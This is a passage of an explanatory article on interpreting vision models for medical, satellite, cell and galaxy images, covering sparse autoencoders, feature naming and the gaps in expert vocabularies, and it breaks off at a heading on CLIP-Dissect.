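# Interpreting vision models in medicine, remote sensing and science when concept names are scarce

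## What does it mean to interpret a vision model, and when do words run out?

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and returns something a person can use, such as a tumour grade, a land-cover map or a list of similar galaxies. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data, so nobody writes its rules by hand, and nothing in the finished model describes in plain language what it has learned. Interpretability researchers try to work out which properties of an image the model responds to, and which of those properties its output depends on.

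Everyday words can mostly explain what a vision model responds to in photographs of dogs and street scenes, and researchers have built their tools around this. Explaining a model's output is harder for specialist images. A pathologist checking a machine's cancer grade needs to know whether the grade rests on the shape of the glands or on something irrelevant in the slide. An agency that acts on a crop map needs to know where the model has mistaken forest for fields. The words for such an answer are sometimes missing from a tool's vocabulary, and sometimes experts don't have them.

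### From image to embedding

Many current vision models cut an image into small square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which they refine over many layers. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) divided images of prostate tissue into tiles about 128 micrometres wide. They obtained 16 embeddings per tile, each with 1,536 numbers and covering a patch about 32 micrometres wide. Satellite models can produce an embedding for each pixel. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied two public collections of embeddings that summarise a year of observations for every 10-metre square of land. AlphaEarth uses 64 numbers per square and Tessera uses 128.

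The models behind these embeddings are foundation models, which developers train once on a very large set of unlabelled or loosely labelled images and then reuse for many tasks. Training without labels relies on exercises whose answers are in the images themselves. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) describes the usual ones for galaxies. In one, the network learns to produce matching embeddings for two altered copies of the same galaxy image, perhaps rotated or cropped. In another, it learns to fill in hidden patches. Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, used the second method to train a model on three million images from the Euclid space telescope, hiding 90 per cent of each one. After such training, a small labelled set is often enough to fit a simple predictor on top of the embedding. However, because the training doesn't specify which concepts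 to learn, there is no list of concepts to check the network against.

Reading an embedding one number at a time rarely works, because most of the numbers respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call such numbers polysemantic, and call a number monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. Benson and colleagues measured this on AlphaEarth. They sorted the classes of published maps into 20 concept groups, such as "water" and "cropland", and tested how well each number on its own separates pixels of a class from other pixels. Their score was the AUROC, the probability that a random pixel of the class ranks above a random pixel from elsewhere (0.5 is chance). Counting 0.65 or better in either direction as a match, they found that the median number matched 12 of the 20 groups. Some of that overlap may be due to geography, since different kinds of land cover occur together. *A gene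 informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) also describes single dimensions of pathology embeddings as very polysemantic, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces the same observation about single neurons through artificial and biological networks.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025) express it as a formula in *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*. An embedding *x* is roughly a sum of concept directions, *x* ≈ *z*₁*W*₁ + *z*₂*W*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*W*ₘ, where each *W* is a direction, each *z* measures how strongly that concept is present, and almost all the *z* are zero for any given image. The number of concepts, *m*, can then be much larger than the number of entries in *x*. For example, two numbers can hold three concepts if the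 three directions point 120 degrees apart and the concepts seldom occur together. If the first axis lies along one of these directions, the first number changes with all three concepts and the second with two, and no rotation of the axes reduces this mixing.

The useful unit is usually a direction. A feature here means any direction or unit inside a model, or inside a helper network attached to it, whose activation researchers can measure on any image. Mixing several meanings in one number can also cause practical problems. Benson and colleagues give the example of a number that encodes deciduous forest in the region where someone trained a map and irrigated cropland elsewhere. The map would predict forest on the cropland, and a check for unfamiliar inputs could miss the error because the two kinds of pixel lie close together in the embedding.

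### Isolate, gather, name, test

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. For vision models, it helps to split description in two, because finding the right images and finding the right word fail in different ways. This gives four steps, each of which relies on something from outside the model: isolating a feature, gathering images that show it, naming it, and testing the name.

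One way to isolate a feature is to start from a concept, collect labelled images of, say, striped things, and look for the direction in the model's embeddings that corresponds to them. This needs a labelled dataset and can only find what somebody thought to look for. The alternative is to start from the model and split its embeddings into candidate features without labels. Researchers now mostly do this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few learned directions. This needs only a large set of images, but the resulting features have no names.

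To gather evidence about a feature, researchers run an image collection through the model and keep the top-activating images, those on which the feature is most active. The choice of collection can change how they interpret the feature. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, looked for a "Brazil" feature in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, and found one that was active on Brazilian scenes. Its top-activating images in ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, were of lamps. Had they looked only at pictures of Brazil, they would have given it the wrong name. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) acknowledges a further limit in pathology, which is that the search cannot find patterns absent from the cohort and so may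 miss an unknown number of them. Some older methods instead synthesise an image that excites the feature, but Stevens and colleagues warn that such images can be unrealistic or misleading.

A person can look at the images and propose a name, or a vision-language model can do it, having learned from captioned images how well a phrase fits a picture. Either way, the name comes from a concept vocabulary, the set of named concepts available to a field or naming tool. The everyday vocabulary has unexpected gaps. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) points out that ImageNet has no galaxy category, even in its larger version with some 22,000 classes. The problem is more basic for satellite pixels, which contain nothing to read. When a feature of a language model fires on a passage, another language model can read that passage, but Benson and colleagues had to take the meaning of a 10-metre pixel from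 maps of what is on the ground.

It is easy to confuse testing whether a model uses a feature with testing whether the feature's name is correct. Stevens and colleagues test whether the model uses a feature by changing the feature's value, rebuilding the embedding, adding back whatever the sparse version failed to capture, and comparing the model's output before and after. When they altered a feature for a bird's markings, the predicted species changed as expected. This shows that the feature affects the output, but not that its name is correct. Checking the name requires either new images for which someone already knows whether the concept is present, or a generator that can add the concept to an image and remove it. Both are plentiful for photographs but scarce for most of the kinds of images discussed below.

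### What specialist images contain

An everyday photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), which all measure visible light. *Extending Decoupled Attention to Dense Prediction and Masked Training for Multi-Channel Images* (2026) contrasts this with microscopy and remote sensing, where each channel measures something different. Models and tools made for photographs are built to take three channels, so researchers often reduce their data to three.

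A CT scanner measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, on the Hounsfield scale, where air is −1000 and water is 0. Radiologists view a slice through a window with a level *L* and a width *W*. Values below *L* − *W*/2 turn black, values above *L* + *W*/2 turn white, and the greys cover only the values in between. This increases contrast, as *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT* (2025) explains, but loses all detail outside the window. *RIQE* (2026), a reference model for scoring CT images, uses a much wider range because any soft-tissue window removes the detail in lung tissue. *SliceWorld* (2026), a system that writes CT reports, combines a lung window in red, a soft-tissue window in green and a bone window in blue. That keeps all three views, but the lung window squeezes 1,500 Hounsfield units into 256 levels, about six units to a level, and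 a model could not have learned from photographs what the colours mean.

Stained tissue presents the fewest difficulties. Pathologists dye thin sections with haematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei purple and most of the rest pink, and a slide scanner records an ordinary colour image. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding words for what the image shows.

In fluorescence microscopy of cells, each channel is one stain. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026) uses two public datasets, one with five channels and one with six, made with Cell Painting, a protocol that dyes several parts of the cell at once. *CHAMMI-75* (2025) reports that the number of channels generally ranges from one to dozens. Keeping only three of six channels would discard half the stains, so researchers widen the model's input layer instead, for some models by copying the filters it had learned for colour. Laboratories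 also choose their stains for each study, so the fourth channel may show different parts of the cell in different datasets.

For satellite images, the loss from using only visible light has been measured. The European Sentinel-2 satellites also record near-infrared and short-wave infrared bands. In *Towards True Multispectral Vision-Language Models for Earth Observation*, Wolf, Rolih and Čehovin Zajc (2026) tested their own model on seven datasets, and it scored 46.4 on average with ten Sentinel-2 bands and 41.2 with only the three visible ones. The largest gain, 8.4 points, came on a flood-mapping dataset. In one scene where the water did not stand out in visible light, the model found the full flooded area only with all ten bands. Extra bands do not guarantee better results, though. Of two earlier vision-language models that accept them, one gained 0.4 points and the other lost 9.4. Wolf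 and colleagues also note that few multispectral images have captions and that those captions are based on the visible bands, which limits their own model too. A model may therefore detect water in the infrared even though all the captions it learned from describe the visible picture.

Galaxy surveys record brightness through a few filters. Of the surveys used for *AION-1* (2025), one has five filters and another has four. The range of brightness is so wide that the model's developers compress it mathematically before training. Converting such data to JPEG compresses the range crudely. *Capturing star formation activity from compressed photometric images of galaxies* (2025) warns that this can dim or lose the bright emission from a galaxy's centre, which comes from matter falling into a black hole. No naming method can recover a concept if the evidence for it was lost before the image reached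 the model.

### Three ways to lack a word

Even with all the channels in place, naming can fail, and the right response depends on who lacks the word.

Sometimes experts have a word that the tool lacks. "Architectural distortion" is a standard mammography finding, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) compares the neurons of a mammography vision-language model with a list of clinical terms, and the model seemed not to have learned this one. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that the finding is subtle and rare in the training data. In astronomy, many galaxy labels come from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers answer a fixed tree of questions about each image. Wu and Walmsley found features outside that tree, including one for dust lanes in disk galaxies seen edge-on. Astronomers have a name for dust lanes, but a tool limited to the questionnaire's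 terms cannot supply it.

When a term exists but the tool lacks it, researchers can supply it through more captioned examples, a better list of terms, or expert labels. Zafeiriou and colleagues used outlines drawn by pathologists to link 69 of their 2,048 features to established terms such as "cribriform glands" (glands that look like a sieve). The other 1,979 features stayed unnamed. Some may correspond to terms that the outlines didn't cover, and others to no existing term.

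In a boundary gap, by contrast, experts share a word but disagree about where it applies. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2024), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, assembled 1,015 images of prostate tissue with the help of 54 pathologists. Three pathologists independently marked each image, using terms agreed in advance. The team measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would give. It averaged 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands, but was only 0.18 for compressed glands and 0.145 for single cells. For comedonecrosis, which is dead tissue inside a tumour gland, it ranged from below zero in some groups of readers to 0.85 in others. The readers already knew each sample's overall grade and had a median of 15 years' experience, so inexperience is unlikely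 to explain the disagreement.

A better naming tool cannot resolve disagreement among readers, since there is no single right answer for it to learn. Mittmann and colleagues preserved the disagreement by training their model on soft labels, which record how the readers' votes split at each pixel. The model learns to predict that split. Even so, disputed terms tend to be dropped in later work. When Zafeiriou and colleagues reused these annotations, they excluded compressed glands, single cells and one other class because two or more readers had marked the same spot too rarely for reliable modelling.

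In a vocabulary gap, nobody has a word for the feature a model relies on. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a model to predict survival from tissue slides and then examined what its risk scores reflected. Known clinical features, such as tumour stage and grade, explained 18 per cent of the variance in the scores. The team then used a separate image-similarity model to sort patches of tissue into 200 clusters without labels, and these explained 73 to 80 per cent. Two hundred predictors will usually explain more than a handful, but ten of the clusters alone still explained 57 to 61 per cent. The cluster most strongly associated with high risk showed small groups of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The team named it the "tumor-adipose feature", and annotators could then recognise it with 87.0 to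 95.5 per cent accuracy.

More labels would not have helped in the colorectal case, because nobody could label the pattern until somebody had noticed it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that such cases will be common. They distinguish concepts that people and machines share from those that only people have and those that only machines have, and they recommend coining new words for the last kind. With a familiar word, they argue, researchers can too easily assume that the machine's concept is the human one. To the objection that a long enough description in existing words will always do, they reply that such descriptions are too clumsy to reason with. The colorectal case partly supports both positions. Three pathologists described the cluster well in existing terms, but a short name and a set of example images gave other people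 something definite to look for. A coined word helps only if people can learn to see what it refers to, which is harder in some other cases. Wu and Walmsley report that some of their galaxy features remain difficult to interpret, and Donhauser and colleagues work with differences between cells that can be very hard for human experts to interpret.

New terms also need rules for what they cover. In the same year, pathologists working independently described a pattern they named SARIFA, in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no other tissue between them. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* calls the tumor-adipose feature "very similar but not identical" to SARIFA. In colorectal cancer, SARIFA requires at least five tumour cells touching fat, whereas the tumor-adipose feature began as a cluster of image patches with no minimum cell count.

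## How can a model's features be separated when no one has labelled them?

To find patterns that nobody has named, such as tumour cells next to fat, researchers usually use sparse autoencoders, which need no labels. They refined the method on language models and then had to adapt it to images of cells and galaxies.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an embedding *x* and computes an activation for each of *m* features, where *m* is usually larger than the number of entries in *x*. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the embedding. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version, which for a single feature *i* amounts to:

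*zᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ* · (*x* − *b*) + *cᵢ*)

*x̂* = *b* + *z*₁*W*₁ + *z*₂*W*₂ + … + *zₘWₘ*

Here *eᵢ* is the list of weights that the encoder multiplies with the embedding, *Wᵢ* is the feature's direction, and *b* and *cᵢ* are constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise a loss:

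*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *zₘ*)

The first term is the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, increases with the size of the activations, and λ sets its weight. Neither term uses labels. Stevens and colleagues used this version to find their features for bird markings.

For example, if an embedding is *x* = (3, 4) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), one active feature reconstructs the embedding exactly, because *x* = 5 × (0.6, 0.8). If the dictionary held only the two axes, the best single feature would be (0, 1) with an activation of 4. That would leave an error of (3, 0), which accounts for 9 of the embedding's squared length of 25, or 36 per cent. Using both axes would also reconstruct *x*, but the penalty would be larger because the activations would add up to 7 instead of 5. If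 many embeddings lie along (0.6, 0.8), training will tend to move a direction there. Researchers hope that a direction which recurs in this way corresponds to something in the images, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations. When only the diagonal feature is active, the loss is (5 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest at *z* = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the activation is 4.5 instead of 5, so the reconstruction is 10 per cent too short. Researchers have to find λ by trial and error, because it controls the number of active features only indirectly.

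Gao and colleagues avoid both problems by dropping the penalty and using TopK, an older rule that keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. On language models, TopK gave better reconstructions than the L1 version for the same number of active features, and the gap widened as the dictionary grew.

A fixed *k* gives a nearly empty image as many features as a crowded one. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the *n* × *k* largest activations across a batch of *n* embeddings, so the number of features can vary between embeddings. In one of their language-model tests, some inputs had a single active feature and others had more than 80. After training, they switch to a fixed threshold so that an embedding's features don't depend on the rest of the batch. They estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest activation kept in each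 of many batches.

Many of a dictionary's features can go unused. With TopK, a feature that never ranks among the largest gets no signal from the reconstruction loss, so it never improves. Researchers call such features dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of features were dead when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7 per cent, in a dictionary of 16 million features, by setting the encoder's initial weights equal to the decoder's directions and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. But in the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), dead features increased when only about 15 features could be active at a time, even with the auxiliary loss.

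Larger dictionaries can also leave gaps in general features, because training for sparsity favours narrow ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that was active on female words in children's stories. In a larger dictionary, which had a separate feature for "Lily", the general feature no longer responded to that name. Activating one feature is sparser than activating two, so the specific feature had absorbed part of the general one. A feature for spiral galaxies could similarly stop responding to barred spirals, and someone who looked only at its top-activating images might never notice.

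A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, counters this by requiring several reconstructions at once:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*(first *m*₁ features)‖² + ‖*x* − *x̂*(first *m*₂ features)‖² + … + ‖*x* − *x̂*(all *m* features)‖² + auxiliary loss

In the main experiment, the nested sizes ran from 2,048 features to 65,536. The first 2,048 have to reconstruct the embedding on their own, so they stay general, while later features can specialise. Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption on a language model, using features for the first letter of a word. With 40 active features on average, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. The reconstruction explained 70 per cent of the variance, compared with 72 per cent for BatchTopK, and training took about 50 per cent longer. Nesting reduces absorption and splitting, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of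 Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that it does not eliminate them.

### Features in images of cells

Language models learn from text, and many vision models learn from captions, so their features might be easy to find only because human words shaped them. Donhauser and colleagues raised this worry and tested the approach on two models trained only on cell images. The models, with 330 million and 1.9 billion parameters, were masked autoencoders, which are trained to fill in hidden patches of an image. The six-channel images showed cells in which researchers had silenced a gene, cells they had treated with a drug, and untreated cells.

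The team cut the images into crops of 256 × 256 pixels and averaged the 1,024 patch embeddings in each crop into a single embedding, which had 1,024 numbers in the smaller model and 1,664 in the larger. They took the embeddings from a middle layer, where they expected more abstract concepts than at the end of the network. Labels played a small part, because the team chose the layer that gave the best accuracy on one of their later tests. They then trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on 40 million embeddings, with at most 100 features active for each embedding.

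#### Choosing features in rounds

Donhauser and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with an algorithm they call iterative codebook feature learning (ICFL). For each embedding, it runs 20 rounds of the following steps:

1. Choose the five directions that align best with what remains of the embedding.
2. Find the activations of those five that bring the reconstruction as close as possible.
3. Subtract that reconstruction and pass the remainder to the next round.

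Training then adjusted the directions to reduce the final error while holding the activations fixed. Every 100 training steps, the team also replaced one direction in each nearly parallel pair with a random one.

The toy dictionary shows why subtraction helps. An encoder whose weights equal the decoder's directions gives the three features activations of 3, 4 and 5 for *x* = (3, 4). Keeping the two largest gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 8), which counts the vertical part twice. A trained encoder can learn to avoid this, but subtraction avoids it from the start because nothing remains to explain after the diagonal direction is removed. In real embeddings, removing the dominant directions early lets later rounds pick up features largely unrelated to them. The idea comes from matching pursuit, a signal-processing method, and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an autoencoder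 that applies it one direction at a time.

Donhauser and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was active less than once in 100,000 cases late in training. By this measure, 7,640 of the 8,192 TopK features were dead, but only 55 of the ICFL features. When the team also rescaled the embeddings by whitening, the counts rose to 8,026 and 341. TopK then had only 166 working features, and because it uses 100 for each crop, a working feature was active on about 60 per cent of the crops on average. A feature active that often can hardly represent a single gene or cell type. Tuning may explain some of the gap, since Gao and colleagues kept 93 per cent of the features alive in a far larger TopK dictionary.

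#### Why untreated cells act as weak supervision

A dictionary trained to minimise squared error concentrates on whatever varies most. In cell images, that is mostly variation found in every experiment, such as cells being at different stages of division. Features that capture this variation are of little use to a biologist who wants to know what a gene does.

Donhauser and colleagues therefore whiten the embeddings using untreated cells, a technique that *Correcting Nuisance Variation using Wasserstein Distance* (2017) traces to earlier work on cell imaging. They measure the mean of the untreated cells' embeddings and the axes along which they vary. They then shift and rescale the space so that untreated cells have mean zero and variance 1 along every axis, and apply the same transformation to the treated cells.

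Suppose untreated cells have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis, because of cell division, and 0.5 along a second axis. Knocking out a gene moves cells by 1 along the second axis. Before whitening, cell division dominates the loss with a variance of 100, while the knockout adds a squared shift of only 1. After whitening, the variance from cell division is 1 and the squared shift is 4.

This is supervision because someone has to label the untreated cells, and those labels identify variation the dictionary should discount. The supervision is weak because the labels don't specify what any treatment does or which effects to look for. Getting the labels takes laboratories no extra work, since they already include untreated cells in their experiments.

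Whitening can also shrink a real effect, such as that of a drug that stops cell division, or amplify a low-variance axis that contains only measurement noise. *MorphoHELM* (2026), a benchmark for cell-image embeddings, tested each normalisation step separately and found that whitening made results worse in most cases, although it did not test dictionaries. Donhauser and colleagues, by contrast, found that leaving out whitening clearly reduced the biological information in their reconstructions. It is hard to tell how much of that benefit came from using untreated cells in particular. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) whitened embeddings without any control group, and the accuracy of predicting a concept from a single feature rose from 0.754 to 0.809.

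#### What the features kept and what they lost

To measure how much biological information the reconstructions kept, Donhauser and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. They trained one set on the original embeddings and another on the reconstructions, for five tasks. For every task except predicting the experimental batch itself, they tested the probes on experiments left out of training, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the batch.

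| What the probe predicts | Classes | Accuracy on original embeddings | Signal left in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 97.2% | Almost all |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 87.8% | Almost all |
| Gene silenced with short RNA molecules (siRNA) | 1,138 | 51.6% | A substantial part |
| Gene knocked out with CRISPR, strong effects only | 5 | 94.6% | Almost all |
| Functional group of the knocked-out gene | 39 | 32.1% | A substantial part |

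The accuracies give each class equal weight, so guessing among the 39 gene groups would score 2.6 per cent. The original embeddings score higher than this, so they contain information about the groups. The dictionary loses some of that information, mainly about the subtle changes that people find hardest to see, where a new concept would be most useful. But it preserves information about the experimental batch, which a model could use as a shortcut.

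Donhauser and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the dictionary method may be too crude, the models may be too small, or the embeddings may not store subtle changes as straight directions. Model size seems to matter, since the larger model did better on both subtle tasks. The choice between ICFL and TopK made little difference to probe accuracy. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* that ten features recovered up to 87.8 per cent of the performance of medical image embeddings. As the cell results show, features can recover much of a model's performance and still lose the finest distinctions.

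ICFL features were easier to connect with a biological label than TopK features. The team scored a feature's selectivity as the share of images with a given label on which it is active, minus the share for other images. ICFL features consistently scored higher. The scores were still modest for the gene groups, where more than 100 features reached 0.1. A feature active on 15 per cent of one group's images and 5 per cent of the others would score 0.1.

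The team then compared ICFL with CellProfiler, a program that measures cells using features designed by experts. They averaged 964 CellProfiler features over the cells in each image and counted a feature as active when its value was unusually high or low. They set the cut-offs so that about 100 features were active. For each silenced gene, they compared the most selective feature from each set. The ICFL features were almost as selective as the handcrafted ones, and the two sets tended to do well on the same genes (correlation 0.71). But CellProfiler scored best with about 300 active features, so the limit of 100 put it at some disadvantage.

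Although the two sets score similarly, each CellProfiler feature comes with a definition, while someone still has to interpret each ICFL feature. The embeddings may also miss some of what CellProfiler measures. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) found that embeddings from several cell-image models predicted CellProfiler's brightness and texture measurements well but its shape measurements poorly.

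#### An expert's check on single cells

Donhauser and colleagues compared the model with an expert, cell by cell, on one feature associated with knocking out genes for adherens junctions, the structures that hold neighbouring cells together. Without them, cells become small, round and isolated. CRISPR doesn't work in every cell, so the images also contained cells that looked untreated.

An expert classified 124 cells in five images, judging 31 to look like untreated controls and the other 93 to look affected. The team separately made a heatmap of each image, colouring every patch by how closely its embedding aligned with the feature's direction. In the heatmaps, 27 of the 31 control-like cells (87 per cent) were dark and all 93 affected cells were bright. This match is surprising because the dictionary was trained on averages over whole crops, which contain no information about which cell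 is which. However, the test covered only one feature, and the team chose the five images from the eight that matched it best.

The heatmaps also make the feature harder to name. The brightest areas formed rings around the affected cells, and the team suggests that the feature responds to the absence of actin, a structural protein, where it would normally be found. Heatmaps for some other genes were brightest where there were no cells. In such cases, a biologist cannot identify the feature by looking for a visible structure in the bright regions.

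Donhauser and colleagues also see signs that the model itself uses linear directions for biological concepts in its internal processing. In the larger model, only a 512-dimensional part of the embedding passes to the layers that draw the hidden patches. The rest of the embedding predicted genetic perturbations as accurately as the whole, while the part passed on did worse than a random part of the same size. This evidence is indirect because it comes from probes, not from changing a feature and observing the output.

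### Features outside the Galaxy Zoo questions

Astronomers can compare a model's features with the known concepts in the Galaxy Zoo questionnaire. Wu and Walmsley did this for two models of Euclid images. One was their own masked autoencoder, trained without labels. The other, Zoobot, was trained to predict how volunteers answer the Galaxy Zoo questions, first on about a million galaxies from other telescopes and then on 170,000 from Euclid.

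Wu and Walmsley trained Matryoshka sparse autoencoders with a BatchTopK rule on both models' embeddings and compared them with principal component analysis (PCA), which also needs no labels. PCA finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. For every feature or component, they calculated the rank correlation with the volunteers' votes on each possible answer and kept the strongest, ignoring its sign. They then averaged these values over the leading components and the most frequently active features.

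| Directions compared | Zoobot (trained on Galaxy Zoo) | Masked autoencoder (no labels) |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, first 5 | 0.618 | 0.455 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top 5 | 0.402 | 0.589 |
| PCA, first 64 | 0.176 | 0.434 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top 64 | 0.296 | 0.523 |

In Zoobot, PCA mostly recovered the questionnaire that volunteers fill in, which isn't surprising because the model was trained on their answers. The first component separated smooth galaxies from those with discs or other features, as the first question does. After about 30 components, Wu and Walmsley could no longer identify what the components showed. The sparse autoencoder's features kept a moderate correlation much further down the ranking, although the leading 64 explained less of the variance (83 per cent, against 90 for PCA).

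Besides the dust lanes, the features outside the questionnaire included one for elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. These features came from Zoobot, so a model trained only to answer a fixed set of questions had kept information that those questions didn't cover.

The masked autoencoder's higher correlations are little evidence of how well it represents galaxies. Its features responded mainly to flaws in the images, such as saturated stars and ghost reflections, which volunteers can also report in their answers. Wu and Walmsley suspect that the model devoted much of its embedding to these flaws because it had to reconstruct them in training.

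Wu and Walmsley recognised the dust lanes and companions from the top-activating images. They report no test in which other astronomers named the features independently. They also tried to predict each feature from all the Galaxy Zoo votes together, reasoning that a feature the votes cannot predict may be new. They note that such a feature may instead mix several unrelated concepts, and the measure cannot distinguish the two. Their random baseline leaves open how well a random direction in the embedding would correlate with the votes. Pure noise would correlate far more weakly than any figure in the table, but a random direction isn't pure noise and might correlate quite well.

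Some of the galaxy features are hard to interpret, perhaps partly because galaxies vary continuously in colour, tilt and brightness. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that a sparse autoencoder can spread a continuous property over many features, each covering part of the range. A feature that is active only for discs tilted between, say, 50 and 60 degrees would be puzzling on its own. Looking at related features together may work better.

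Physical measurements can give features a clearer meaning. In *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, Wu (2025) built the TopK rule into a network that predicts a galaxy's properties from its image, so that only four of 512 features can be active at once. In a network that estimated metallicity, the abundance of oxygen in a galaxy's gas, two features predicted it with a typical error of about 22 per cent, nearly as well as an ordinary network did. Two principal components from an ordinary network gave roughly twice the error, measured on a logarithmic scale.

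One of the two features responded to red, face-on galaxies with bright cores and indicated high metallicity. The other responded to blue, edge-on discs and indicated low metallicity. But the survey measured each galaxy through a fibre that covers only part of it. In edge-on discs the fibre picks up light from the outskirts, where metallicity is lower, so the second feature partly reflects this sampling bias. Wu could recognise the bias because astronomers had already described it.

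A test on another galaxy model, AION-1, was less favourable to sparse autoencoders. AION-1 takes an image and a map of where the survey's software detected a source. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, shifted this map by 25 pixels without changing the image. The model's estimate of the galaxy's brightness typically changed by 79 per cent. Kendiukhov then tried to repair the estimate by adding a direction to the model's internal embeddings.

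The simplest direction was the average embedding with correct maps minus the average with shifted maps. Adding it restored 64 per cent of the loss, and PCA restored 68 to 73 per cent. Directions built from 15 sparse dictionaries restored 26 to 75 per cent, depending partly on the random seed used in training, and 13 of the 15 did worse than the simple subtraction. Dictionaries that reconstructed the embeddings well did not necessarily restore more of the loss. One dictionary reconstructed the embeddings 7.6 times better than PCA with the same number of components, but the dictionary with the best reconstruction restored only 54 per cent.

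Kendiukhov knew in advance which contrast to look for and could produce as many examples of it as needed. Under those conditions, subtracting two averages takes less compute than training a dictionary and usually works better. Subtraction would not have found the dust lanes, because the Galaxy Zoo answers cannot be used to separate galaxies with dust lanes from those without.

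## How well do automatic tools name features in specialist images?

Wu and Walmsley recognised their dust lanes by looking through the images by eye. Few experts have time to do that for a dictionary of thousands of features, so researchers have tried to automate naming since 2017. They developed their tools on everyday photographs, and the versions for scans and tissue slides still have some of the same weaknesses.

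### From labelled pixels to written descriptions

The earliest tool, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), chose names from a fixed set of more than a thousand concepts, each with an English word as its name. The concepts came from Broden, a collection that merged several public datasets. In Broden, every pixel has a colour name, people outlined the objects, parts and materials, and scenes and textures have labels for the whole image.

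For each unit in a network, the tool marks the 0.5 per cent of image locations where the unit is most active. It then compares the marked area with the outlines of every concept:

score = area inside both ÷ area inside either

The unit takes the name of the best-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04. The threshold has to be low because the marked area is small. If dogs cover 5 per cent of the pixels, a unit that responds only to dogs can score at most 0.1.

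Bau and colleagues asked online raters to check names for the units of a network that recognises places. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 per cent of the tool's names in the last layer tested and 37 per cent in the first. They accepted 91 and 82 per cent of the names written by people. Broden, the tool's set of labelled images, has few words for the simple colours and textures that early layers respond to. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will also score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. A low score may therefore mean either that the unit is meaningless or that its name is missing. Adding a name requires someone to outline the concept in many images, and for prostate glands only a pathologist can do that.

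Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the fixed set with free text. They took 20,000 units from seven vision models, collected the 15 images that activated each unit most, and asked three people per unit to describe what the highlighted regions had in common. From these descriptions they trained a tool called MILAN. One part estimates *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person would give description *d* to the images *E*. Another estimates *p*(*d*), the probability of that description for any unit at all. MILAN picks the description with the highest value of

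log *p*(*d* | *E*) − 0.2 log *p*(*d*)

The second term favours specific phrases. Suppose "colourful objects" has a probability of 0.10 for these images and 0.05 in general, while "splashes of water" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.0001. The first phrase is more likely for the images, but the second scores higher (−0.68 compared with −1.70), so MILAN picks "splashes of water".

MILAN's descriptions matched human descriptions better than Network Dissection's did, but MILAN did worse on unfamiliar material. Hernandez and colleagues report that it described brass instruments as noodle dishes. In other cases it used vague phrases or described the background. Retraining it for CT would require radiologists to write thousands of new descriptions.

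### CLIP-Dissect, step by step

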